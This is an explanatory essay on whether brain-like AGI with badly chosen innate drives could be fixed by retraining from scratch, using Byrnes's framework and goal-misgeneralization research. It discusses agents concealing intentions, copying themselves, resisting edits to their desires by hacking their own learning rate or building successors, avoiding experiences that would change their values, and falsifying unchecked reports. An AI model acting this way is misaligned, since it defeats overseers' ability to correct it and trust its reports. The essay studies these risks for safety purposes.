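# Retraining brain-like agents from scratch to correct badly chosen innate drives

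## Innate drives, learned values and what a rerun would change

A brain-like agent is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that learns and chooses by the same general principles as the human brain, whatever hardware it runs on. It would start out knowing almost nothing and learn from long experience, as a child does. A small set of innate drives would guide that learning. These are built-in reward signals that make some situations good or bad for the agent before it has learned anything, as pain and sweetness do for a newborn. Developers would have to write these drives, which evolution supplied in animals, and they could write them badly.

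One remedy for badly chosen innate drives is to correct them and retrain the agent from scratch. Nobody has tried this, because no such agent exists. The arguments for and against it rest on indirect evidence from neuroscience, present-day learning systems and the biology of animals and people.

Jacob Cannell comes closest to advocating the remedy. In online posts from 2010 and 2022, he proposed raising and testing agents in a closed simulated world, which he later called a simbox. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, supplies most of the framework and many of the doubts. His fifteen-part series on artificial general intelligence (AGI) built on the brain's principles appeared in 2022. He announced its completion in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* (2022) and described a substantial revision in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026).

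### The two subsystems

Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they "learn from scratch". A part learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only through learning within that animal's lifetime. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of the series, he estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. He calls these parts the learning subsystem. An artificial neural network also learns from scratch if its connection strengths, or weights, start as random numbers. The learning subsystem can still have a great deal of inborn structure. On Byrnes's account, the genome fixes its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as the speed of learning in each region, but supplies no learned content.

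The remaining tenth, mostly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the steering subsystem. In *Two subsystems*, the third post, Byrnes compares its contents, such as rules for getting goosebumps when cold or contracting certain muscles to vomit, to the special-purpose rules in corporate tax software. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead connects directly to one that makes the animal run, with no learning in between. The steering subsystem also sends rewards to the learning subsystem, which is how it got its name. Byrnes argues that a squirrel's cortex and a human cortex run vaguely similar learning algorithms, but learn different things mainly because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while the human brainstem rewards high social status, among many other things. He admits this is a simplification.

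In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The finding, cited in an essay sympathetic to Byrnes in the magazine Asterisk, fits Byrnes's theory, since a collection of specialized instincts should need more kinds of parts than a general learner does. It falls well short of proof, and according to the same essay, the theory is far from validated in its details.

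Byrnes thinks the brain as a whole runs a version of model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward, and the model-based kind has three parts. A world-model, which the agent learns mostly by predicting its own sensory input, holds its understanding of the world and of itself. A value function estimates how much reward a given thought or situation is likely to lead to. A planner generates possible thoughts and actions and keeps those with a high estimated value. When a child touches a hot stove, the pain lowers the estimated value of touching stoves. The world-model later lets the child recognise a different stove, and the planner rejects the idea of touching it.

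The steering subsystem has no direct access to the concepts in the world-model. Nothing in the brainstem represents debt or popularity, and no genome could specify in advance which neurons would come to represent them. Byrnes proposes that learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, connect the world-model to the steering subsystem. He calls them thought assessors. Each one learns to predict a single steering signal, such as salivation, tears or reward, from what the cortex is currently representing. If thoughts of kittens shivering in the rain have tended to come before crying, the predictor for crying learns the association, and the thought alone can then bring on tears, even though the inborn circuit for crying contains nothing about kittens. The value function is the thought assessor for reward.

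### How a drive grows into a value

In Byrnes's account, explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, are distinct from innate drives and emerge from those drives together with learned content. An agent's learned values are what it wants and plans for once it has grown up, and they need not resemble the drives.

*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) proposes an innate human drive called Approval Reward, which makes other people's approval rewarding. Suppose a twelve-year-old girl spends her Saturdays in her uncle's joinery workshop, and he admires a dovetail joint she has cut. Her steering subsystem responds to the signs of approval in his face and voice and issues a reward. Her value function had not predicted this reward, so the prediction error raises its estimate for the thoughts that came just before the praise, of the tight joint and the clean edge. The next week those thoughts score well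 when she is deciding what to do, and so, a little less strongly, do the steps that lead to them, such as sharpening the chisel. Over the years the higher estimates spread through much of what she knows about wood, so that at thirty she recuts a joint at the back of a drawer even though no customer will ever look there.

In Byrnes's model, the habit can continue without an audience for two reasons. First, when the steering subsystem has no information of its own about a thought, it uses the value function's estimate, so a learned liking can drive behaviour without new praise. Second, imagining how one would look to another person can be rewarding. In either case, she now loves good joinery even though none of her innate drives is about wood.

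The same drive could have led elsewhere. In a family that laughed at her jokes and ignored her carpentry, she might have grown up wanting to be funny. Had the chisel slipped on that first Saturday, she might have spent the next one at the swimming pool. A compact way to write all this is

V = f(drives, upbringing, seed)

Here V is the agent's learned values, and f is the whole learning process, including the algorithm and wiring. The upbringing is the environment and the agent's experiences during training. The seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights and the agent's exploratory actions. Nobody can write f out and solve it for the drives that would produce a desired V, so developers would have to run an agent through a lifetime and look at the result. The inputs also interact. A stronger curiosity drive would take a young agent to different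 places and people, so correcting the drives also changes its experiences, even if the starting environment is identical.

A rerun is a new training run from an untrained state with the drives, the upbringing or only the random seed changed. On a deterministic machine, repeating the run with all three unchanged would reproduce the faulty agent. Every rerun also discards what the old agent learned, including both its harmless skills and its unwanted values.

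### One lifetime as one training run

Retraining from scratch makes sense only if developers can start, stop and repeat an artificial childhood. In Byrnes's account, an animal's lifetime corresponds to one training run, which takes an agent from an untrained state to adult competence. He thinks the length of a run is very hard to predict but could plausibly be weeks to months, compared with decades for a human. Developers could then make a thousand copies of the trained adult and give each a different job, with only some further training. Every copy would inherit any fault in the original's values.

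Byrnes expects programmers to write most of the steering subsystem by hand, as researchers today usually write the reward functions of reinforcement-learning agents. But a trained image classifier could serve as the equivalent of the inborn human face detector, and an automated search might set the relative strengths of the drives.

Some innate drives are probably necessary for general intelligence. Byrnes names curiosity, and perhaps an inborn pull towards human speech and activity, though developers might be able to switch these off once the agent had learned enough. Other human drives seem optional. His main example is the social instincts behind sympathy, guilt and fairness, and he cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that a mind can be highly capable with very different social instincts. Developers could also invent drives unlike any found in animals, such as a drive to increase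 a company's bank balance. Byrnes expects them to try such drives early, because they are easy to write and work well while the agent is weak. They stop working once the agent can borrow the money or hack into the bank's website.

Much of the appeal of retraining comes from hand-written drives, which developers could edit directly. The drives would be a modest amount of readable code, while the learned values would lie somewhere in an enormous unlabelled web of learned connections. If an evolution-like search had built the entire agent from nothing, which Byrnes considers unlikely, there might be no identifiable steering subsystem to correct. A rerun would give developers another attempt at the drives, but they would still need to know what to write. Byrnes holds that nobody yet knows how to write any drive that would definitely keep such an agent under control, and that nobody understands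 the human social instincts well enough to copy them.

A brain also differs from a trained language model in that it never stops learning. Engineers train a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, and then release it with its weights fixed, so a conversation changes only the temporary activity inside the network. Byrnes gives the example of a brain-like agent that has learned that demand curves usually slope down and then reads that many studies find no unemployment from minimum wages. The agent revises its world-model to reconcile the two, and the same algorithm makes the same revision whether the agent reads the studies before or after release. Byrnes considers this continual learning essential to any brain-like system.

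He thinks it is also bad for safety. He compares the agent to an incoming president who sincerely wants to resist corruption throughout her term. She can give her bank passwords to an honest accountant and stay in touch with a level-headed friend, but she cannot guarantee what she will want later. Similarly, an agent that sincerely tries to be helpful today might not in six months, after more reading and thinking, so V only measures it at a particular time.

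### Disagreement over whether AI will take this form

Many AI researchers doubt that any of this machinery is necessary. According to Asterisk, they think a sufficiently large and sophisticated language model might store enough knowledge to do without continual learning, and might predict well without an explicit world-model in its design. If they are right, Asterisk concedes, Byrnes's account of the brain has little to offer AI safety. Byrnes replied in his 2026 revision that people impressed by exam results overlook how far language models are from, for example, founding a company and building it up over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. Asterisk notes that his picture of future AI overlaps substantially with that of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who also expects general intelligence to come from something other than language models. Byrnes forecasts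 that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it could be sooner or later.

The neuroscience is also disputed. Byrnes lists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby among those who would probably reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, since they hold that evolution equipped it with specialised modules. If they are right, developers could still build an agent that learns from scratch, but human childhood would be a poorer guide to how it would turn out, because the agent would lack inborn content that a child relies on.

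### The remedy as a loop, and its four conditions

The remedy is to raise the agent, inspect it, correct its drives and raise it again from scratch. Researchers already do this with small agents. In what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop," they train the agent and see what it does. If that isn't what they intended, they turn it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes credits the loop with much of the success of today's reinforcement learning, but he expects it to fail, catastrophically and irreversibly, once agents become good enough at planning in the real world. Applying the loop to a brain-like agent depends on four conditions.

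1. **Developers find the fault in time.** A capable agent with unwanted values could foresee that its programmers will shut it down or edit it if they notice. On Byrnes's argument it would plan around this as it would around any other obstacle, by concealing its intentions and perhaps copying itself elsewhere. The inspection has to succeed before the agent reaches that level. Reading its learned connections directly might help, but Byrnes warns that there could be millions of entries to interpret and that they would go on changing.

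2. **A rerun is affordable.** The developers need the computing power and the time to repeat a whole training run, probably more than once, and the willingness to withdraw an agent that may already be earning money. Byrnes raises a related worry about stopping an agent for repeated inspection: a more careless competitor would let its own agent run at full speed.

3. **Results repeat well enough.** If the seed had a large influence on V, a well-behaved agent after the correction might owe its conduct to luck. Developers could not then credit the new drives, or count on the next agent they raised with them.

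4. **Inspection predicts later conduct.** The developers examine an agent at the end of its upbringing, and what matters is how it behaves afterwards, in the world, while it continues to learn.

Byrnes argues that developers can choose a brain-like agent's childhood environment but not the real world, which has more influence over a long enough period. He compares them to parents whose child behaves as they taught at home but, after years in a distant city, adopts habits that suit life there. He suggests, as a starting point, that the agent's eventual values depend on its drives and on the world as it is, and hardly at all on its childhood. If so, the drives are the main thing worth correcting, and an inspection at the end of childhood would examine values that the agent is going to outgrow.

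## Working out whether the drives, the upbringing or chance is at fault

Suppose developers raise an agent to run a hospital's supply store, then find that it ignores requests from some of the staff. Its learned values depend on its innate drives, its upbringing and the random seed, so any of these could be at fault. The developers will naturally suspect the drives first, because they wrote them and can read them. But perhaps everyone the agent served while growing up wore a blue uniform, and it learned to serve people in blue. Or perhaps a chance event in its first weeks, which another agent with the same drives would have escaped, made it avoid certain people. Changing the drives would fix neither problem and might introduce new ones.

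If the developers have trained only one agent, its bad conduct could be due to its drives, its upbringing or chance. To find out which, they have to rerun the training, changing the drives, the upbringing or the random seed while keeping the other two fixed. If the drives are at fault, the bad conduct recurs with new upbringings and new seeds, and stops when the drives change. If the upbringing is at fault, agents raised in that environment develop the bad conduct whichever drives they have, and agents raised elsewhere do not. If chance is at fault, the bad conduct disappears when the developers change only the seed.

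### A crossed experiment of twenty runs

A crossed experiment pairs every version of one factor with every version of the other. Suppose the developers write two sets of drives. Drives A reward the agent whenever the stock on its own shelves rises, and drives B reward it whenever somebody receives what they asked for. Both sets also penalize the agent when a person catches it in a false statement.

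The developers also build two upbringings. In upbringing 1, all the staff wear blue and the store stands alone. In upbringing 2, the staff wear all sorts of clothes, and a second store next door is often unlocked. The developers run five seeds for each of the four combinations, 20 runs in total. Every adult agent then faces the same test situations. The results below are invented. Each number shows how many of the five agents had the fault.

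| Fault (invented results) | Drives A, upbringing 1 | Drives A, upbringing 2 | Drives B, upbringing 1 | Drives B, upbringing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoards dressings that the wards need | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores staff who are not in blue | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Refuses to enter the cold room | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes stock from another store | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Falsifies stock counts that nobody can check | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

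The drives are at fault for the hoarding. Nine of the ten agents with drives A hoard and none of the ten with drives B do, while the upbringing makes hardly any difference. If the drives had no effect, all nine hoarders would have drives A in only about one in 17,000 such experiments.

Ignoring staff who are not in blue is an upbringing fault. It appears in nine of the ten agents from upbringing 1 and in none from upbringing 2. Replacing drives A with drives B would not have fixed it, since all five agents with drives B and upbringing 1 have the fault.

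The cold-room fault seems to be due to chance. The two agents that have it share neither drives nor upbringing, and for each of them, four other agents with the same drives and upbringing don't have it. Perhaps both got locked into it while exploring. A fault like this can mislead developers who make only one rerun. If it turns up in a tenth of all runs, a single new agent with rewritten drives will be free of it nine times out of ten, even if the rewriting did nothing. Five new agents would all be free of it 59% of the time. A later section covers how large chance variation is.

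Taking stock from another store needs both drives A and upbringing 2. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. It can be measured by comparing the difference the drives make in each upbringing:

(A2 − B2) − (A1 − B1) = (5 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 5

For hoarding, the same sum gives (4 − 0) − (5 − 0) = −1, which is close to zero. The drives gave the agent a reason to want more stock, and the unlocked door let it learn an easy way to get some. In the table, either new drives or a locked door would remove the fault. New drives are the safer correction for an agent that never stops learning, because an agent raised with drives A and a locked door could still learn to hoard if it found an unlocked door after release.

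All 20 agents falsify counts that nobody can check, and the experiment can't show why. The cause could be the penalty that both sets of drives contain, something the two upbringings share, or the learning algorithm. A crossed experiment can only reveal the effects of the factors it varies. It also relies on the tests exposing the fault, so an agent that hid its aims would make the count of faulty agents wrong.

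### Experiments in which the reward was right

Two upbringings can differ in many ways and still share the feature that causes a fault. The fault then appears in agents from both, and the developers may wrongly blame the drives. This mistake is easy to make in cases of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained with a correct reward learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training.

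Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

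This behaviour appeared with several seeds. The reward was not at fault, since the agents received it only for reaching the coin. The 100,000 levels differed in layout, but in all of them going right led to the coin. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents pursued the coin far more reliably.

In another of their games, agents collected keys and earned reward only for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to gather every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

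Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment with ten seeds. Agents trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it. In a second game, agents earned a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught them, and they could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so they ate fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced some time without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200. This change in upbringing removed the fault without any change to the rewards.

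Shah and colleagues explain such cases by noting that two different sets of learned connections can do equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere. Which set an agent ends up with depends on the learning algorithm's biases and on chance factors such as the starting weights. They contrast this with specification gaming, in which the designers' feedback is itself wrong. Specification gaming counts as a drive fault here.

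Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent exploiting a faulty reward scores highly on it, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly. Before paying for any rerun, the developers of the hospital agent could therefore check how much reward it received while it was misbehaving. A hoarder with drives A would have been collecting reward all along. An agent with drives B that turned away a nurse in green would have been losing reward, which points to the upbringing or to chance.

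A brain-like agent would go on learning, so it might notice the lost reward and correct a fault in its upbringing, but only if the damage can be undone. Shah and colleagues tested something similar with an agent that earned reward by chopping down trees and never stopped learning. The more trees were left standing, the faster they grew back. As the agent became skilled, it cut down nearly all of them and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the agent drove the trees to extinction and never recovered.

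All these agents were small and played simple games, several of which were designed to produce the failure. The experiments prove that an agent can still learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but they give little idea of how often this would happen to an agent with a rich upbringing.

### How much variety, in what order, and with what luck

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) later looked more closely at the upbringing in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varying the share of training levels that distinguished the true goal from a substitute. They first proved that a small share may not be enough. For example, if the coin is somewhere unusual in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs to the right loses at most 1% of the available reward. A training process that stops within 1% of the best possible score could therefore produce that agent.

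Their experiments used three maze games and varied the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the games until the share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough. Together with the 2% figure from CoinRun, these results suggest that developers could not assume that a share that is safe in one task would be safe in another.

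The same researchers also tried choosing the levels adversarially. Their system trained the agent on levels with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese in a maze has high regret wherever the cheese is in an unusual place, so the system gives it more and more of those mazes. In one game this prevented the fault with a share of 1%, where ordinary training had failed. The method was less reliable when the system had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past results, and in the game with keys and chests one version did worse than ordinary training. The method also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels. If the drives are wrong there too, more practice on those levels will reinforce the wrong behaviour.

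The order of experiences can also matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. They then trained 96 of these agents in a second stage, usually with a different object as the goal. Afterwards, they offered every agent a choice between two objects, in 276 pairings. Agents still valued features of their first goal after a second stage that no longer rewarded those features. If the two goals shared a feature, swapping the stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences.

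Order had a fairly small influence overall, since a predictive model that ignored it did almost as well as the researchers' own. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. They argue that the large number of training sequences serves a similar purpose to using several seeds, but their data don't show how much of the result from any one sequence was due to luck.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the role of chance directly. They started from a result by Langosco and colleagues, whose agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Offered a yellow gem or a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a simplified version of the task, changing only the random seed. Most also preferred the yellow gem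 to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line while others still chose the gem.

The agents' preferences varied mainly because of how they received their images, as three separate grids for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and the green grids, and each agent had come to rely more on one or the other, apparently at random. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green grid would then go for a green line. This accounted for much of the variation but not all of it.

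The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Only one was both fully competent and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line. Testing five seeds per combination would almost certainly miss a fault that rare. The seed also determined which levels an agent trained on, so some of the apparent effect of chance came from slight differences in upbringing. To separate the two, developers would need one seed for the agent and another for its world.

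### A drive fault that a rerun repeats

The falsified stock counts in the invented table are based on an example from *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). A penalty for lying sounds better than a penalty for getting caught lying, but Byrnes argues that they are the same drive in practice, because the reward function can respond only to lies that somebody or something detects.

If the supply agent reports forty boxes when there are thirty, it receives this penalty when a nurse recounts them. On days when nobody recounts, the false report saves the agent some work without a penalty. After enough of both experiences, it expects a penalty for false reports that somebody will check, but not for the rest. Nothing in the reward log would look wrong, since the agent is doing what its drives reward.

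The agent would learn the same thing if the developers reran its training with a new seed or doubled the penalty. If somebody caught every lie during its upbringing, honesty and avoiding detection would earn exactly the same reward, as the coin and the right-hand end did in CoinRun, and the agent could learn either. Even if it learned honesty, it would keep learning after release, in a world where many lies go undetected. The developers would therefore need a different kind of signal.

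Byrnes also doesn't think that a good upbringing could make up for missing drives. In response to the popular suggestion of raising the AI in a loving human family, he says that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, sometimes from birth, and that the stories often end in terrible injuries. In effect, these people ran half of a crossed experiment, keeping the human household and changing the drives. This is loose evidence, since a wolf's brain differs from a child's in more than its drives.

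Byrnes also quotes an older argument by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that children who respond well to kind but strict parents do so because evolution built that response into humans, and that an AI without it would not acquire it by being treated kindly. On this view, upbringing can only draw out responses that the drives make possible.

Life experience still matters a great deal. Byrnes notes that people raised in very different cultures and religions end up with systematically different ideas of a good and ethical life, and that extreme neglect in childhood does severe harm. He proposes, in what he calls a somewhat oversimplified account, that an agent needs both suitable social instincts and suitable life experience to end up with goals that are good for other people.

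He therefore qualifies his starting assumption that childhood hardly affects an agent's eventual values. That might be true given unlimited time, but he expects an AGI to take irreversible actions quickly. It could also modify itself more easily than a person can, and so make its childhood desires permanent. If developers traced a fault to the upbringing, they could not count on the agent growing out of it.

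## Choosing between a fresh start and new drives for the existing agent

Suppose the developers of the hospital agent have traced its hoarding to drives A, which reward fuller shelves, and want to replace them with drives B, which reward meeting requests. The agent has spent months learning the hospital's layout, suppliers and staff routines, and starting again would throw all that away. The developers could instead put drives B into the existing agent and either let it go on learning or first clear its learned likes and dislikes while keeping its knowledge.

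In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes between changing an agent's desires and changing its reward function, which is upstream of them. Giving an agent new drives changes its reward function. This affects the agent's plans mainly by changing its value function, which takes experience, so the hospital agent would still want full shelves on the morning after the edit.

| | World-model | Value function | Habits | Plans |
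|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drives only | Stays and keeps growing | Starts with the old estimates, which experience slowly revises | Continue until they stop paying | Serve the old values at first |
| Value reset | Stays and keeps growing | Starts again from nothing | Lose the estimates that supported them | Have no learned purpose until new values form |
| Full restart | Starts again from nothing | Starts again from nothing | Disappear | Disappear |

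In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes compares habits to caching, where a computer stores a result so that it doesn't have to work it out again. The hospital agent may once have planned to keep back a box from each delivery because it wanted fuller shelves, but now it does so without planning.

### Why old values can outlast the old drives

A simple learning rule shows how this happens. After each experience, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards the reward it received:

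new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose the agent values keeping back a box at 10, and drives B give it nothing for doing so. Its estimate falls by a tenth each time it keeps one back, to 9 after one box and about 1.2 after twenty. Suppose it also values emptying the wards' cupboards into its own store before a flood at 10. If no flood comes, it never acts on that value and the estimate stays at 10, so the agent could look cured for years. A real agent would generalise, so some of what it learned about boxes would carry over to floods, but the developers couldn't tell how much.

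Many learning algorithms partly use the agent's own estimate of future reward as the target for learning, instead of waiting for the final reward. If the agent still values a full storeroom highly, the algorithm will keep reinforcing steps towards one for a while, even though drives B give no reward for them.

Byrnes takes a human parallel from the writer Scott Alexander. If just thinking of a spider makes someone's heart race, nothing in the brain signals that garden spiders are harmless. The fear can survive thousands of encounters, and removing it may take carefully designed exposure therapy. Developers could try something similar by staging floods for the hospital agent. But they would have to know which situations to stage, and the old values most likely to survive are those nobody has thought to test.

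The most direct experimental evidence comes from Brown and Young's maze agents, which still valued features of their first goal after a second stage of training stopped rewarding those features. The agents were unaware that anyone was changing their goals.

### An agent that sees the edit coming

A more capable agent might understand what new drives would do to it. Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". The hospital agent could similarly predict that a week of handing out dressings on the wards would make it enjoy doing so, and that its shelves would then empty. That outcome is bad by its present values, so it would find reasons to stay in the basement counting boxes. Drives B would be running the whole time, but the agent would do almost nothing that they reward.

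*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* also lists more direct methods. The agent could hack into itself to lower its learning rate, or build a successor with different code for updating desires. It could also give itself a way to inspect each change before it took effect and undo the ones it disliked. People can do hardly any of this because brain surgery is much harder than editing software.

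We should expect such resistance because most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps wanting to achieve them. Byrnes imagines a man making steady progress on a years-long nuclear disarmament project. Somebody offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because his project would suffer.

Byrnes considers this argument a very strong default but not a certainty. People fear brainwashing, yet they often welcome changes in their own desires over the decades and call it growing wiser. An agent might likewise have some other desire that led it to accept the edit, or even to seek it. Resistance would also be welcome in an agent whose desires were already good, because it would protect those desires from corruption. But developers who are unsure whether their agent's desires are good can't know whether to encourage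 resistance. If the agent does keep some of its desires from changing, which ones it keeps will depend on what it happened to learn early, and perhaps on the random seed.

A value reset gives the agent less opportunity to defend its old desires. The developers could switch the agent off, clear its value function and switch it on again without those desires. If they changed only the drives, the agent would still have its old desires throughout the transition, along with all its skill at pursuing them. But neither a value reset nor a full restart stops an agent from acting before the developers switch it off.

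### What a kept world-model still contains

A value reset is possible only if the agent's values are separate from its knowledge. Byrnes expects beliefs and desires to occupy two distinct but connected learned structures. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, expects a single larger structure that contains both implicitly. If Wentworth is right, there may be no value function that developers could clear without damaging the agent's knowledge.

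Even a clean reset might leave the agent helpless. Byrnes discussed this problem for a different plan, in which developers give one concept, such as "human flourishing", a very high value and set everything else to zero. An all-knowing agent could still work out that it had to recharge its battery to help anyone, but a real agent would probably neglect the battery because it needs to place some value on useful intermediate steps. He suggests letting the old values fade gradually while the agent forms new ones. That is awkward for developers who want to be rid of the old values, because some would stay active while the new ones formed.

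The kept world-model would also contain the old agent's picture of itself. After a value reset, the hospital agent would still remember withholding dressings and would still see itself as an agent that does this. It would also remember which doors are unlocked and which counts nobody checks. Nobody has tested what an agent would do with such memories once it no longer had the desires behind them. They might be harmless, but if drives B were also flawed, the old knowledge would help the agent find the flaw quickly. For instance, an agent rewarded for meeting requests could create a shortage, wait for requests to come in and then meet them. A newly started agent would have to discover how to cause a shortage, and the developers might catch its first clumsy attempts.

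The developers would also have to reset the other thought assessors, such as the predictor for crying. If they left these in place, the old agent's reactions could help shape the new agent's values.

Finally, the agent might remember its developers and know that they reset agents whose conduct displeases them. That would spoil any later test in a simbox, which relies on agents not knowing about the outside world. A full restart removes this knowledge, but if the developers had worked out which of the old agent's connections stood for "dressing" or "nurse", they would have to do that work again, because a new agent would store the same ideas in different places.

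### Evidence from resets and warm starts

No experiment has compared these three options by their effect on an agent's values. Machine-learning researchers have compared similar options by their effect on skill, though much of the best-known work is several years old. That research addresses the narrower question of whether a network that has already learned one thing is a good starting point for learning another.

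*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) compared fresh starts with "warm starts", in which a network continues from weights it has already learned. Some image classifiers trained on half of a dataset and then on all of it, while others trained on all of it from the beginning. Both groups fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started ones did worse on new images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, an 18-layer network scored 74.4% after a warm start and 78.0% after a fresh one. On the harder CIFAR-100, the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%. Even a few passes through the first half of the data lowered the network's later accuracy on new images. On house-number images, the same network scored almost equally well after either start (93.5% and 93.6%).

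Ash and Adams also found a compromise. Before the second round of training, they shrank all the old weights towards zero and added a little random noise. The network then learned faster than a fresh one and lost little or none of its accuracy on new images. This would be less attractive for correcting values, because in some simple networks, shrinking the weights makes the network less confident but leaves its answers the same. A value function treated this way might still rank hoarding above sharing, at least until new experience changed the order.

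The effect can be more severe in agents that learn by trial and error. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, then updated it 100,000 times on those points alone. The agent then trained normally, but it still hadn't recovered after almost a million new steps. The researchers call this tendency to overfit early experience the primacy bias.

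In a second experiment, the researchers trained a new network with random weights on the experience of a failing agent. The new network learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. This showed that the experience was good enough, but the old network had been unable to learn from it.

The researchers then tried resetting agents at regular intervals. They cleared some or all of the network's layers but kept the stored experience. Across 26 Atari games, one algorithm's typical score rose from 0.380 to 0.478, on a scale where 1 is human performance. On simulated robot tasks, two other algorithms' scores rose from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Resets did not help on some tasks, and also clearing the stored experience made performance much worse.

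These resets are the closest thing in current practice to a value reset. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that the stored record works as a kind of world-model, so the agent forgets its behaviour but keeps its core knowledge. But the comparison makes a value reset look more promising than it is. The record lists events without the old agent's interpretation of them. Its rewards were also correct, whereas the hospital agent's record would be full of rewards from drives A. Unless the developers recalculated all of them using drives B, a fresh network would learn to hoard again.

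An old agent can also influence a new one by teaching it. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022), a new agent first imitated an existing Atari-playing agent and then gradually stopped relying on it. The student beat its teacher in 75% of runs, with a fortieth of the teacher's training. An agent trained from scratch for the same short time reached only about 39% of the teacher's score.

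That saving is the reason to keep something from the old agent. But when the researchers used two teachers with similar scores, the same kind of student performed differently depending on its teacher, so it had evidently picked up more than skill. Agarwal and colleagues warn that reusing agents could "carry forward the bias or undesirable traits" of earlier systems. They didn't test whether goals carry over, and their student had the same reward as its teacher.

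One of their results also favours keeping the old agent. In a simulator for steering high-altitude balloons, no agent trained from scratch matched an existing controller that had trained for 40 days on a broader simulator. The best result came from continuing to train that controller. An agent retrained from scratch would lose such experience and have to repeat it.

### Whether an old network can go on learning

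More recent papers call the underlying problem loss of plasticity. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2025), in *AltNet*, say that a network has lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a fresh network. They note that nobody knows the precise cause. Inactive neurons and growing weights often accompany the problem, but researchers have found counterexamples to every proposed indicator. The explanations described in *SingularClip* (2026) include training targets that keep moving and a loss of curvature in the error surface that guides learning. If developers knew the cause, they might be able to repair an old network and leave its knowledge intact.

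Maheshwari and colleagues' own method uses twin networks, one of which acts while the other learns from its experience. The acting network is reset at fixed intervals and its trained twin takes over, so an untrained network never controls the robot. Over eight combinations of task and training intensity, a measure of performance throughout training was about 38% higher than for the standard algorithm and 12% higher than for plain resets. A similar arrangement could keep the hospital's store open while a replacement agent learned. However, the replacement would learn from the experience of an agent that hoards, so it would see little of what happens when an agent shares the store's stock.

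Loss of plasticity may not be inevitable. Most experiments switch abruptly between tasks, but *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) presents theory and experiments in which networks keep their plasticity when the world changes slowly. Blending each task into the next also reduced the damage from abrupt changes. Developers could perhaps introduce drives B gradually too, mixing in a little more of them each week. That might preserve the agent's ability to learn, but a capable agent would have weeks to notice the trend and act on it.

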